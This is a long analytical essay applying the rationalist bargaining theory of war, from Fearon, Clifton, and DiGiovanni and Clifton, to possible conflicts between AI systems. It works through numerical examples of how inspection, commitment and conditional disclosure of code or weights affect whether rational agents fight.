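# Mutual transparency and the rationalist causes of war between AI systems

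## The puzzle of costly war, and what inspecting an AI system means

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as a province, and can either divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting uses up lives and resources that both value, so some division would almost always have left both better off. They sometimes fail to agree on one, and the theory's usual explanations are that they hide facts from each other, that they cannot trust each other's promises, or that the thing in dispute cannot be divided.

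Researchers who study advanced AI have taken up the theory because AI systems that act for companies or governments, or on goals of their own, could fall into similar disputes. Another party can in principle read software, which it cannot do with a government, and this difference bears on all of those answers. Mutual transparency means that each agent can read the other's code, its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a neural network behaves) and its stored state. An old idea holds that such agents would never need to fight. How far that is true depends on the cause of war and on what it means to read an agent.

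### Fearon's puzzle

The political scientist Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that an explanation of war has to show what stops the two sides from finding a settlement they both prefer to fighting. It is not enough to show that one side prefers war to its current situation.

Suppose A and B contest a stake worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting whatever the result. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. If they instead divide the stake peacefully, with A getting *x* and B getting 1 − *x*, A does better than war when *x* is above 0.5. B does better when 1 − *x* is above 0.3, so when *x* is below 0.7. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. At *x* = 0.6, for example, each gets 0.1 more than it would expect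 from war, because together they avoid losing 0.2 from the fighting.

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war. If A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *cA* and *cB*, A's share in this range runs from *p* − *cA* to *p* + *cB*, so the range is as wide as the total cost of the war. A change in strength moves the range without changing its width. If each side's cost is 0.1 and A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the range moves from 0.5–0.7 to 0.7–0.9. Costs are measured relative to the value of what is at stake. If the stake became ten times as valuable to both sides and the damage stayed the same, each cost would fall to 0.01, and with *p* at 0.6 the range would narrow to 0.59–0.61. Fearon also notes that two states with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense even if neither expects much damage.

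One side can expect to gain from a war that never happens, although people often explain wars by saying that one side's expected gains exceeded its expected costs. In the example, suppose A starts with only 0.3 of the stake. War is worth 0.5 to A, so A would gain by fighting. But B expects only 0.3 from a war, so it would rather let A's share rise to 0.55 and keep 0.45. In Fearon's simplest model, A picks a new division, B can only accept it or fight, and both know all the payoffs. A then raises its share to 0.7, the most B will accept, and nobody fights. A's expected gain from war therefore explains why the border moves, but not why a war would break out.

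Fearon calls war ex post inefficient because, after any war, both sides would have been better off reaching the same final division without fighting. Since both can foresee this, both have a reason to look for that bargain beforehand. The same idea works outside war. A costly conflict, in the general sense, is an outcome to which every party prefers some other available outcome.

### What the result assumes

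The bargaining range exists only under certain conditions, and most of the interesting trouble comes from dropping them.

One condition is that the stake can be divided finely, so that *x* can take any value from 0 to 1. If A must have all of it or none, neither possible settlement lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and both A and B would rather fight than give up everything.

Another assumption is that both sides are risk-neutral, so that half the stake is worth exactly as much to them as an even chance of the whole. Risk aversion widens the range of divisions both would accept. If each side values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the stake is worth half as much as the whole, A will accept anything above 0.25 and B will let A have up to 0.91. Fearon's proof generalises this by showing that a risk-averse party values any share at least as much as the same chance of the whole, so it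 always prefers a division close to *p* to the gamble of war. A taste for risk can eliminate the range. If each side values a share at its square, A demands about 0.71 and B will concede no more than about 0.45. Fearon thinks that few leaders have had such a taste, since it would mean being willing to gamble away their own regimes, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. We have no comparable reason to think such a taste would be rare among AI systems.

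The model also assumes two parties, each a single decision-maker that bears the costs of war and collects the gains. Real leaders may start wars whose costs fall on soldiers and citizens. Fearon considers such cases very important in practice but sets them aside, remarking that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate label for his subject. The model also leaves out third parties that might tempt either side away from a deal.

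Fighting itself must also be bad for both sides. Suppose A enjoys fighting, and the enjoyment is worth 0.25 to it. War is then worth 0.75 to A, which is more than B will ever concede, so no peaceful division satisfies both.

Finally, the two sides must understand that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. If each is sure of winning, each expects $80 from the fight, and no split gives both of them that much.

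Even when the conditions hold and a range exists, Fearon finds three ways in which rational sides can still end up at war. First, they may have private information about their strength or their resolve (how much a side will endure rather than concede) and an incentive to misrepresent it, so that neither can tell where the range lies. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which both prefer some settlement to war but one of them would later gain by breaking it. Third, the stake may be indivisible, with only a few possible settlements and none inside the range. Fearon thought this last cause logically sound but less compelling than the others, so in his abstract he writes of "essentially just two mechanisms".

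### A wider taxonomy

Fearon's list also depends on the assumption that rational parties will find a peaceful equilibrium if there is one. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent would gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Rationality alone does not guarantee that two agents who have never met will play strategies that form an equilibrium.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022), part of a sequence written with Martin and DiGiovanni, drops that assumption. It assumes only that the agents, which are artificial general intelligences (AGIs), maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose whatever does best on average by their own beliefs and goals. This weaker assumption leaves more ways for things to go wrong, and the paper separates conflicts that can occur in equilibrium from those that cannot.

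| Cause of costly conflict | In equilibrium? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that an agent cannot or will not disclose | Yes | A country attacks because its rival will probably give in quickly, and this rival does not |
| Inability to commit to a peaceful outcome | Yes | Two prisoners would both sign a contract to cooperate, but without one each does better to betray the other |
| An indivisible stake and no way to randomise | Yes | Two factions want the same holy site and cannot draw lots for it |
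| Playing a bad equilibrium although a good one exists | Yes | Two hunters each chase a hare because each expects the other to, when together they could take a stag |
| Miscoordination | No | Two drivers race towards each other, each betting that the other will swerve |
| Fear of agents that punish cooperation | No | An agent refuses all cooperation because it suspects that its counterpart would punish the offer |

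Clifton argues by cases that this list is complete. When agents know everything about each other's strength and goals, a folk theorem from Kalai and colleagues (2010) applies. It shows that any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could secure alone can occur in equilibrium if the agents can make conditional commitments and draw lots together. So if every equilibrium of such a game is wasteful, the agents either cannot commit or cannot draw lots. When agents lack full knowledge of each other, every equilibrium may be wasteful even if they can do both, but only if some agent cannot or will not disclose what it knows. All other games have an efficient equilibrium, so agents who still end up in conflict are playing either a wasteful equilibrium or no equilibrium. In the latter case, either each agent is aiming at a peaceful outcome but has guessed wrongly about the other, or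 at least one has picked a strategy that rules out peace. Clifton can find only one reason for an agent that can make conditional commitments to pick such a strategy, the fear in the last row of the table, and thinks it implausible.

The division is hard to fault, since each case covers what the previous one leaves out. The argument depends mainly on the folk theorem and on the word "rational". The taxonomy excludes agents that misread the evidence or reason badly. By definition, it also excludes conflicts that some agent prefers to every settlement, for example out of spite. Clifton calls the argument informal and allows for a few implausible edge cases.

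The appendix counts indivisible stakes as a cause of inefficient conflict, but according to a footnote to the same text, rational agents who fight over such a stake are not being inefficient. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a lottery the agents have no means of holding still counts as an available outcome, since fighting is inefficient only if a better outcome was available.

### Access, knowledge and commitment

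When people say that AI systems will be transparent to one another, they may mean that one agent can access another's code, weights and stored state. They may mean that it knows how strong the other is, what fighting would cost it and what it wants. Or they may mean that an agent can commit now to what it will do later, even if its wishes change. These are worth distinguishing because an agent can have any one of them without the others.

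A neural network's weights are a very long list of numbers, and someone who has them may still not know what the network will do. Clifton raises the possibility that a complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight depends on factors that are hard to compress into a simpler description, so that a rival could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations of what that civilisation would do in many situations. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how a country with a commanding lead in AI could assure others that it will not use that lead against them, lists several unsolved technical problems that stand in the way of countries proving to each other that their AI systems have particular properties. Rivals can also gain some knowledge of each other without access to their systems, through intelligence services and long acquaintance.

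Knowledge does not guarantee commitment either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game behind the second row of the table, each player does better to defect (to betray the other) whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Two players who understand each other perfectly will still defect. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build superintelligence, points out that verification, unlike commitment, does not change a game's payoffs. Verification is enough in games where each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the payoffs have to change. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes the standard remedy, in which one player commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, so that the other strictly prefers to cooperate.

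Commitment in turn depends on knowledge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a credible commitment as one that other actors believe the committed party will carry out. A promise written in code that nobody else can read may bind its maker tightly without reassuring anyone. This is the best reason to think access matters to commitment as well as to knowledge.

Better information without the ability to commit can do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game between an attacker and a defender whose AI can choose to prove to the attacker that the defender is strong. An attacker that receives no proof concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. Averaged over strong and weak defenders, the defending side does worse than it would with no AI. It could do as well as before if the AI were able to commit in advance to revealing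 nothing. Without that ability, the AI gains by proving the defender's strength whenever it can, so the attacker still takes silence as a sign of weakness.

Game theorists have a standard model of agents that read each other, called the program game. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program reads the other players' programs before it acts. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player would gain by replacing its own program alone. The rules guarantee access, because every program receives the text of every other, and commitment, because players cannot step in after submitting their programs. A pair of programs can therefore sustain cooperation where a pair of ordinary players could not, for instance by cooperating only with exact copies of themselves. The rules do not guarantee knowledge, because a program still has to work out from the other's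 text what the other will do, and the players write their programs without having seen what the other side is writing.

### The optimistic claim

The idea that AI systems might avoid the waste of conflict predates the current generation of AI. In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared the options of two AIs that want to cooperate with those of two corporations. Corporations can trade, but because each side knows things the other does not, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds others, chiefly that of keeping managers faithful to the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could build a third AI to act for both, presumably because they can inspect what they are building, while shareholders cannot inspect a manager.

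The claim is strongest when its premises are explicit:

1. *Showing.* AI systems can show each other their workings, and each can tell that what it sees is what will actually run.
2. *Understanding.* From what an agent shows, the other can work out its strength, its costs and its goals.
3. *Binding.* A promise that an agent writes into its code holds, and the other can see that it holds.
4. *Settling.* Rational agents that know all this about each other choose a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

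It follows that such agents have no costly conflicts. In the example, A and B exchange code, and each finds that A would win six times in ten and that fighting would cost each of them 0.1. They write a division at 0.6 into their programs and do not fight. Showing and Understanding together deal with private information. Binding deals with commitment problems and many indivisible stakes. Two countries could toss a coin for a holy site, for example, but the loser has no reason to give up the site unless something holds it to the result.

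Clifton describes how an AGI might let a rival examine a copy of it until the rival was satisfied about its commitments, or how two AGIs might carry out a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to follow it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing secrets that another party has shown it. A human negotiator can offer nothing comparable, because people cannot forget on demand.

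Clifton also gives reasons to doubt that agents would get as far as Showing. A more transparent successor may take time to design, and an agent that takes that time may fall dangerously behind a rival that does not. The ability to start a destructive conflict could also arrive well before the ability to scrutinise an opponent's inner workings. Both worries apply mainly to an early period, but that period may be long enough for a war. Binding has a different drawback, since it can make threats believable as well as promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of extortion and brinkmanship for this reason. Clifton goes further and suggests that a partial improvement in credibility could increase the total losses from conflict, by encouraging agents to commit to carrying out threats. This suggestion rests on unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that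 works on AI conflict, so it is hard for outsiders to judge.

Rational agents can fail to settle, although settling receives the least argument of the four, perhaps because it looks like a definition of rationality. The bargaining range contains many divisions, and A and B rank them in opposite orders. Suppose that A, before it has seen B's program, binds itself to accept no less than 0.65, and B binds itself to accept no less than 0.45. Either side would have accepted the other's demand if it had not bound itself to its own. Because the demands add up to 1.1, the two agents fight, although both knew from the start that A would win six times in ten and what the fight would cost.

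## Private information about strength and resolve

Two rational sides in a dispute would both gain by sharing what they know about their own strength and resolve, because they would then have a shared estimate of who would win and could see where the bargaining range lies. Fearon therefore concludes that a lack of information explains war only if there is also a reason why the sides don't tell each other what they know, or don't believe what they hear. He argues that each side wants a good settlement as well as a peaceful one, and can often get better terms by misleading its rival.

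### The risk-return trade-off

Suppose country 1 offers country 2 a share of a stake worth 1, and country 2 can only accept the offer or fight. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 knows whether it is weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.7 chance. Country 1 knows only that country 2 is strong with probability *q*.

A weak country 2 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so it accepts any share of 0.2 or more. A strong one expects 0.6, so it accepts only 0.6 or more. Country 1 therefore has only two sensible offers, 0.2 and 0.6, because any offer in between gives the weak type more than it needs and the strong type would still fight.

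- If country 1 offers 0.6, both types accept, and country 1 keeps 0.4 for certain.
- If country 1 offers 0.2, the weak type accepts and country 1 keeps 0.8. The strong type fights, and country 1 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. On average country 1 gets 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*, or 0.8 − 0.6*q*.

The low offer is better when 0.8 − 0.6*q* is more than 0.4, or when *q* is below 2/3. Country 1 gets 0.4 more from the low offer than from the high one if its rival is weak and 0.2 less if its rival is strong, so the low offer is better as long as a strong rival is less than twice as likely as a weak one.

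If *q* is 1/2, country 1 makes the low offer, expects a payoff of 0.5, and ends up at war half the time. A war destroys 0.2, so the expected loss is 0.1, and country 1 bears all of it. If it had known its rival's type, it would have kept 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, an average of 0.6. Country 2 does equally well whether or not country 1 knows its type, because its share always equals what it could get by fighting.

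In this risk-return trade-off, country 1 accepts some risk of war in return for better terms if its rival gives in. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) gives the general threshold for the probability that the rival is strong, below which country 1 makes the low offer. The threshold is the gap between the two types' chances of winning, divided by that gap plus the total cost of war, which here is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2). Lower costs raise the threshold. If fighting cost each side only 0.01, country 1 would make the low offer even if it were 95% sure that its rival was strong.

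Uncertainty about resolve works the same way, so two sides can fight even when they agree about who would probably win. *Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes (Slantchev 2005), gives an example in which A and B contest territory worth $10 billion. Both know that A would win with a probability of 65% and that war would cost A $2 billion, but only B knows whether it would cost B $1 billion or $4 billion. If B's cost is $1 billion, B expects to gain $2.5 billion from fighting and will insist on that much. If it is $4 billion, B expects a net loss from fighting and will give up everything. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B's cost is the low one. A could guarantee peace by keeping $7.5 billion and giving B the rest, but it demands the whole territory because its expected payoff is then $8.35 billion. Slantchev stresses that A has made no mistake if war follows, because it knowingly took the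 risk.

### Talk, signals and inspection

Country 2 cannot get a better offer just by saying that it is strong. If country 1 believed the claim, it would offer 0.6, so a weak country 2 could get 0.6 instead of 0.2 by lying. Both types would therefore claim to be strong, and country 1 would learn nothing and make the same low offer as before. Fearon proves more generally that when statements do not themselves change either side's payoffs, the side making the demand makes the same one whatever its rival announces, and the risk of war stays the same.

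The crisis of July 1914 is one of his examples. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew Russia had reason to make them whether or not it would fight. On 18 July the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how far it supported Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

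A side can make its claims more believable by sending costly signals, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. A signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined side would be unwilling to send it. Actions that create a real danger of war meet this condition well because a determined side fears war less. A rational state may therefore risk war to show that it would fight, and Fearon notes that costly signals can make war more likely overall as a result.

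Inspection avoids the problem because country 1 no longer has to rely on what country 2 chooses to tell it. If country 1 can see country 2's type, it offers 0.2 to a weak country 2 and 0.6 to a strong one. Both types accept, so there is no war, whatever country 1 believed beforehand.

Even an inexact inspection can prevent war. Suppose it tells country 1 that its rival's chance of winning is either 0.45 or 0.55, with each equally likely. The threshold falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 1/3. Country 1's belief that its rival is the stronger type is 1/2, which is above the threshold, so it makes the offer that both types accept. The remaining uncertainty is too small to make the gamble worthwhile. AI systems that can read each other only roughly might therefore still avoid war, but this depends on how much a war would cost. At a cost of 0.01 each, country 1 would gamble again.

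Country 2 might refuse to be inspected, but Jackson and Morelli (2009) argue in *The Reasons for Wars* that refusing would not help it for long. If strong countries can prove their strength, a rival will presume that one that proves nothing is weak. Where there are many degrees of strength, the strongest country reveals its strength first, which gives the next strongest a reason to reveal its own, and so on until only the weakest has nothing to gain by doing so. In the attacker and defender game in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, treating silence as weakness led to a major attack, but here it leads only to a smaller offer, because country 1 would rather bargain with a weak rival than fight it.

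Jackson and Morelli assume that a country which proves its strength receives a share equal to its chance of winning. In the offer game above, however, a strong country 2 gets only 0.6, which it could also get by fighting, so it has no reason to take the trouble to prove its strength. A weak country 2 has good reason to resist inspection if *q* is above 2/3, because it already receives 0.6 without war and inspection would only cut its share to 0.2. A side's willingness to be inspected therefore depends on how the two sides would divide the savings from peace, and on whether the evidence of its strength would show its rival where to attack.

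### The dispute over mutual optimism

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In this explanation, which political scientists call mutual optimism, both sides expect to do well in a war, so neither will accept what the other offers. The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 seems to be a clear case, because the two sides made incompatible estimates. Fearon reports that Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once.

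In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay argue that rational sides could not go to war because both are optimistic about winning. They compare war to a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to bet, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. Suppose Alice rolls a 4. It beats three of the six numbers Bob might have, so the bet looks attractive. But Bob would agree only if he had at least a 4 himself, so the best Alice can hope for is a tie, and she should not bet. The same is true for Bob if he has a 4. Once both understand this, a willing opponent must have a 5 or a 6, so a player with a 5 can at best tie and should not bet either. That leaves only 6s, which tie, and both players would lose the fee. So they never bet, however good their numbers are.

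Their theorem extends this to war under four conditions. Both sides must start with the same beliefs before either learns anything private, and both must draw the right conclusions from what they learn. War must be a public event that both sides know about when it happens. Either side must be able to get a negotiated settlement even if the other stands firm, on terms that do not depend on which of them asked for it. In the proof, the two sides' average chances of winning add up to 1 across all the situations in which they would fight, and so do their average shares in the settlement. Since war also has costs, they cannot both do better by fighting, so at least one of them should ask to settle. Fey and Ramsay show that the result survives some irrationality, such as a leader's habit of ignoring bad news.

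Slantchev and Tarar reply that mutual optimism does cause war, and that the risk-return trade-off is one way it does so. In the offer game, they call country 1 optimistic when it thinks country 2 is unlikely enough to be strong that the low offer is worth the risk, and country 2 optimistic when it is strong. War then happens if and only if both are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay anticipated this argument. Once country 2 refuses the low offer, country 1 knows it faces a strong rival and is no longer optimistic. It would rather offer 0.6 and keep 0.4 than fight for an expected 0.2. It goes to war only because the rules of the game do not let it make a second offer. Fey and Ramsay say that in practice the countries could use a hot line.

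Slantchev and Tarar give two answers to this. The first is that country 1 may still be optimistic after a refusal if there are more than two types. Suppose that country 2's chance of winning is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and that fighting again costs each side 0.1. Country 1's best first offer is 0.15, which only the weakest type accepts. If country 2 refuses and country 1 can make another offer, country 1's best offer is 0.4, which the strongest type would also refuse.

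Their second answer is that the hot line assumption has an implausible consequence. They analyse a game in which country 1 is content with the current division, country 2 is not, and country 1 can always keep talks going after a refusal. War never happens in this game, but the division never changes either, however strong country 2 is. Country 1 has no reason to concede anything, because country 2 cannot fight without country 1's consent. The same is true in Fey and Ramsay's own model, where one side can hold the other to a settlement worse than war. Suppose that each side would win half the time, that a war would cost each of them 1/4 of the stake, and that the settlement gives the second side only 1/5. The second side would rather fight, since it expects 1/4 from war, but the first can impose the settlement on it. A country cannot refuse to be attacked in the way that an investor can refuse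 a trade they expect to lose money on.

This second answer seems to me decisive about war, though part of the dispute is about words. In the later *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay accept models in which either side can start a war, and argue that in these models mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. They require optimism to last until the fighting starts, while Slantchev and Tarar require only that it lead country 1 to make the low offer.

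AI agents that can inspect each other would meet some conditions of Fey and Ramsay's theorem and fail others. They easily meet the publicity condition, because each can see the other's decision to fight. They may well not start from the same beliefs. Two copies of one model would, but systems trained by different developers on different data might not, and reading a rival's assumptions does not give an agent a reason to adopt them. Fey and Ramsay accept that their result can fail when starting beliefs differ. Two agents could therefore exchange all their files and still disagree about how a war that nobody has fought before would turn out. Inspection also does not let an agent impose a settlement. An agent that can see that its rival will attack unless it gets 0.6 of what is in dispute still has to offer that much to avoid war. In this respect, inspectable agents are in the situation that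 Slantchev and Tarar describe.

War also disappears in Slantchev and Tarar's model when country 1 knows its rival's type, so the model does not count against the hope that knowledge would bring peace. Their dispute with Fey and Ramsay matters more when agents can see each other's intentions but not each other's strength. Fey and Ramsay's reasoning works only if willingness to fight is good evidence of strength, as willingness to bet is in the dice game. Slantchev and Tarar object that a weak country also wants to look willing to fight so that it can win concessions. An agent that can read its rival's decision procedure can check whether the rival would fight if refused, so this bluff would fail. Intentions would then be evidence of strength even if the strength itself stayed hidden. A weak agent could still commit to fighting after a refusal, but then it would not be bluffing.

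### Why one inspection is not enough

So far country 2's strength has been fixed, so country 1 could learn it once and rely on it afterwards. Meirowitz and Sartori argue in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008) that the parties can create uncertainty about their strength themselves by arming in secret.

A change to the offer game shows why they might. Suppose that everyone knows country 2 is weak, but that it can secretly become strong at a cost of 0.1 before country 1 makes its offer. If country 1 were sure that country 2 had not armed, it would offer 0.2, and country 2 would do better to arm and fight, which would bring it 0.5 after the cost of arming. If country 1 were sure that country 2 had armed, it would offer 0.6, and country 2 would do better not to arm. In equilibrium, country 2 therefore arms with probability 2/3, which leaves country 1 indifferent between the two offers,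 and country 1 makes the high offer with probability 3/4, which leaves country 2 indifferent about arming. War happens when country 2 has armed and country 1 makes the low offer, which has a probability of 1/6, even though neither side had private information at the start.

An inspection before country 2 decides whether to arm would change nothing here, because it would only confirm what country 1 already knew. To prevent the war, country 1 has to see country 2's strength when making its offer, so inspection has to be continuous and cover any build-up. For an AI system, that would include the hardware and weapons it controls, which may not appear in its code. An inspector would also have to notice if the system's developers retrained it or gave it new goals after the last visit.

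Continuous inspection would still leave some waste in this example. If country 1 can see whether its rival has armed, country 2 arms openly every time, receives 0.6, and is left with 0.5 after paying for its weapons. War disappears, but the average loss is 0.1 with or without inspection, because the extra spending on arms exactly cancels the saving from peace. Both sides would prefer a deal in which country 2 stayed unarmed and received 0.55. That deal fails unless country 2 can commit to not arming and country 1 can commit to giving it 0.55, so with inspection the remaining obstacle is commitment rather than private information.

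### Long wars

If hidden strength causes wars, fighting should end them by revealing strength. Continuing Slantchev's example, suppose that each battle costs B $0.5 billion if it is weak and $0.1 billion if it is strong, and that A will concede $2.5 billion once it believes B is strong. One battle reveals little, since even a weak B would pay $0.5 billion to gain $2.5 billion. Five battles would cost a weak B the full $2.5 billion, while a strong B would still be $2 billion ahead. If B is prepared to fight all five, A can therefore believe that it is strong. Inspection would give A the same information without the battles.

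This account fits most wars between states, whose median length since 1815 is under six months, but it fits long wars badly. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), notes that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. He quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite accurately. Since they keep fighting anyway, something else must be preventing a settlement.

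Powell's other objection concerns wars that begin because one side has learned more. In the standard models, a country that knows what its rival would accept always prefers to concede it, since conceding leaves it better off than fighting. But in the 1930s Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. The models imply that Britain should have offered more as it learned more, but it fought instead. Powell allows that Germany may also have been unsure whether Britain would fight over Poland, though he thinks this explains the war of 1939 better than it explains the German air offensive of 1940. He does not reject informational explanations, and he suggests that commitment problems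 often operate alongside them.

Two AI systems that inspected each other could find themselves in Britain's position, and inspection would make the war start sooner. Inspection might also make their wars rarer but longer. Jackson and Morelli expect wars over hidden strength to end soon after the fighting reveals it, whereas a war between sides that cannot trust each other's promises may go on until one of them wins or the costs become unbearable. If inspection prevented the wars over hidden strength, most of the remaining wars would be the longer kind.

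## Disclosure when showing strength also shows weakness

In the offer game, inspection reveals only whether country 2 is strong, but real inspections usually reveal more. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study the case where the evidence of a side's strength also reveals something its rival could use against it. They show that war can then follow even though the strong side could prove its strength at any time, and that rational agents can avoid this war if each can make its disclosure depend on what the other has committed to do.

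### The weak point

As before, country 2 has a 0.3 chance of winning if it is weak and a 0.7 chance if it is strong, country 1 thinks the two equally likely, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton give country 2 a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 does not know which, but it can make a sneak attack on either, whether or not there is a war. Suppose that if it hits the right place, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.2, and if it hits the wrong place, it loses 0.15. Country 1 would lose 0.025 on average by guessing, so it does not try. But inspectors who assess country 2's army also find out where the weak point is.

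If a strong country 2 lets inspectors in, country 1 offers 0.6 and country 2 accepts. Country 1 then attacks the weak point, because nothing stops it, and country 2 ends up with 0.4. If country 2 refuses inspection, country 1 offers only 0.2, and country 2 fights, expecting 0.6. A weak country 2 also refuses, since inspection would leave it with nothing instead of 0.2, so country 1 cannot infer anything from the refusal. War therefore happens whenever country 2 is strong. The two sides together get 0.8 from war and would get 0.9 from inspection followed by the sneak attack, but country 2 does better from war.

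Jackson and Morelli's argument, in which one disclosure prompts the next until silence means weakness, does not apply to this game. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, point out that the argument requires every silent group to contain someone who would strictly gain by disclosing. Here nobody would, because disclosure brings a strong country 2 no benefit and lowers its payoff by 0.2. Ali and colleagues show that when the informed side cannot gain by revealing everything, equilibria can range from full disclosure to none.

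Country 2 could avoid the difficulty by proving its strength while hiding the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, notes that this may be impossible when the evidence can't be disclosed in parts. An AI system might have to hand over its source code or all of a neural network's weights, and if the network has no cleanly separated modules, the rival could learn how to exploit it.

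The earlier version also describes a game in which one side can reveal as much or as little as it likes and war still occurs. A village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, and those camped higher up are tougher. An attacker wants to land its paratroopers near them, while the villagers, who live at the foot of the mountain, want the landing as far up as possible. The toughest warriors reveal their position. The others stay hidden because an attacker that has to guess will land above their camp. Some of these hidden warriors end up fighting a war even though another outcome would have been better for both sides.

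### Disclosure with conditions

Conditional disclosure means revealing private information only if the other party is bound to a stated agreement. Country 2 could offer to admit inspectors if country 1 first binds itself not to exploit the weak point, and to give country 2 0.65 if it proves strong and 0.25 if it proves weak. Each type of country 2 then gets 0.05 more than it would without the deal. Country 1 gets 0.35 or 0.75, an average of 0.55, compared with 0.5 from the low offer. DiGiovanni and Clifton's version of the deal gives country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning. With these numbers, country 1 would average 0.5, so it would have no reason to prefer the deal to the low offer.

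Their theorem covers any number of players, each of which may have private information, called its type. Once a player knows its type, it submits a commitment device, a rule for responding to the devices the others submit. The device determines which other players learn the player's type and what action the player takes. All the players can also see a common random signal, which allows them to draw lots.

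In the proof, every player is supposed to submit the same device, which reveals the player's type only to others who have submitted it. If all submit it, each takes the agreed action, which can depend on all the revealed types. If one player submits something different, the others still learn one another's types, but they reveal nothing to that player and take whatever joint action is worst for it.

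Any outcome the players could bring about together can be an equilibrium in this way, as long as it is interim individually rational. This means that each player, knowing its own type but not the others', expects at least as much from the outcome as it could get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the example, the worst country 2 can do to country 1 is to refuse every offer and fight. Country 1 would then get 0.2 against a strong rival and 0.6 against a weak one, or 0.4 on average, so it has no reason to abandon a deal worth 0.55. Conversely, no equilibrium gives a player less than this minimum.

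The device has to withhold private information from a player that deviates. If country 1 refused the deal and still learned where the weak point was, it could attack there during the war and expect 0.5 instead of 0.4, which would weaken the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton observe that earlier devices by Peters and Szentes disclose unconditionally and therefore sustain fewer outcomes.

The theorem extends one by Forges, in which players could make conditional commitments but could not prove their private information. Her agreements had to be incentive compatible, meaning that no player could gain by misreporting its type. The deal above violates that constraint, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.65. If country 1 could not verify country 2's type, any agreement that always kept the peace would have to give both types the same share. A strong country 2 needs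 at least 0.6, so country 1 would get at most 0.4, and it would rather make the low offer and risk war. Verified disclosure removes the need for this constraint, because country 2's device either reveals its true type or triggers the punishment.

The theorem proves only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. By the same theorem, the war that follows from the low offer is also an equilibrium, because it gives each side more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it.

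### From exact copies to programs

If two agents each wait for the other to commit first, neither will ever commit. The devices in the proof avoid this by checking only whether the other devices are the specified ones. They therefore treat any other device as a breach, even one that would have disclosed the same facts and taken the same action. If two developers wrote the same agreement in slightly different code, their systems would punish each other. Early program equilibria that depend on matching code are brittle, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

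DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore give a second construction, which checks behaviour instead of identity. It builds on a program that Oesterheld designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability ε, that program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. At every level there is a probability ε that the program cooperates without simulating further, so the chain eventually ends. Each level above then copies that move, and both programs cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program defects with probability 1 − ε.

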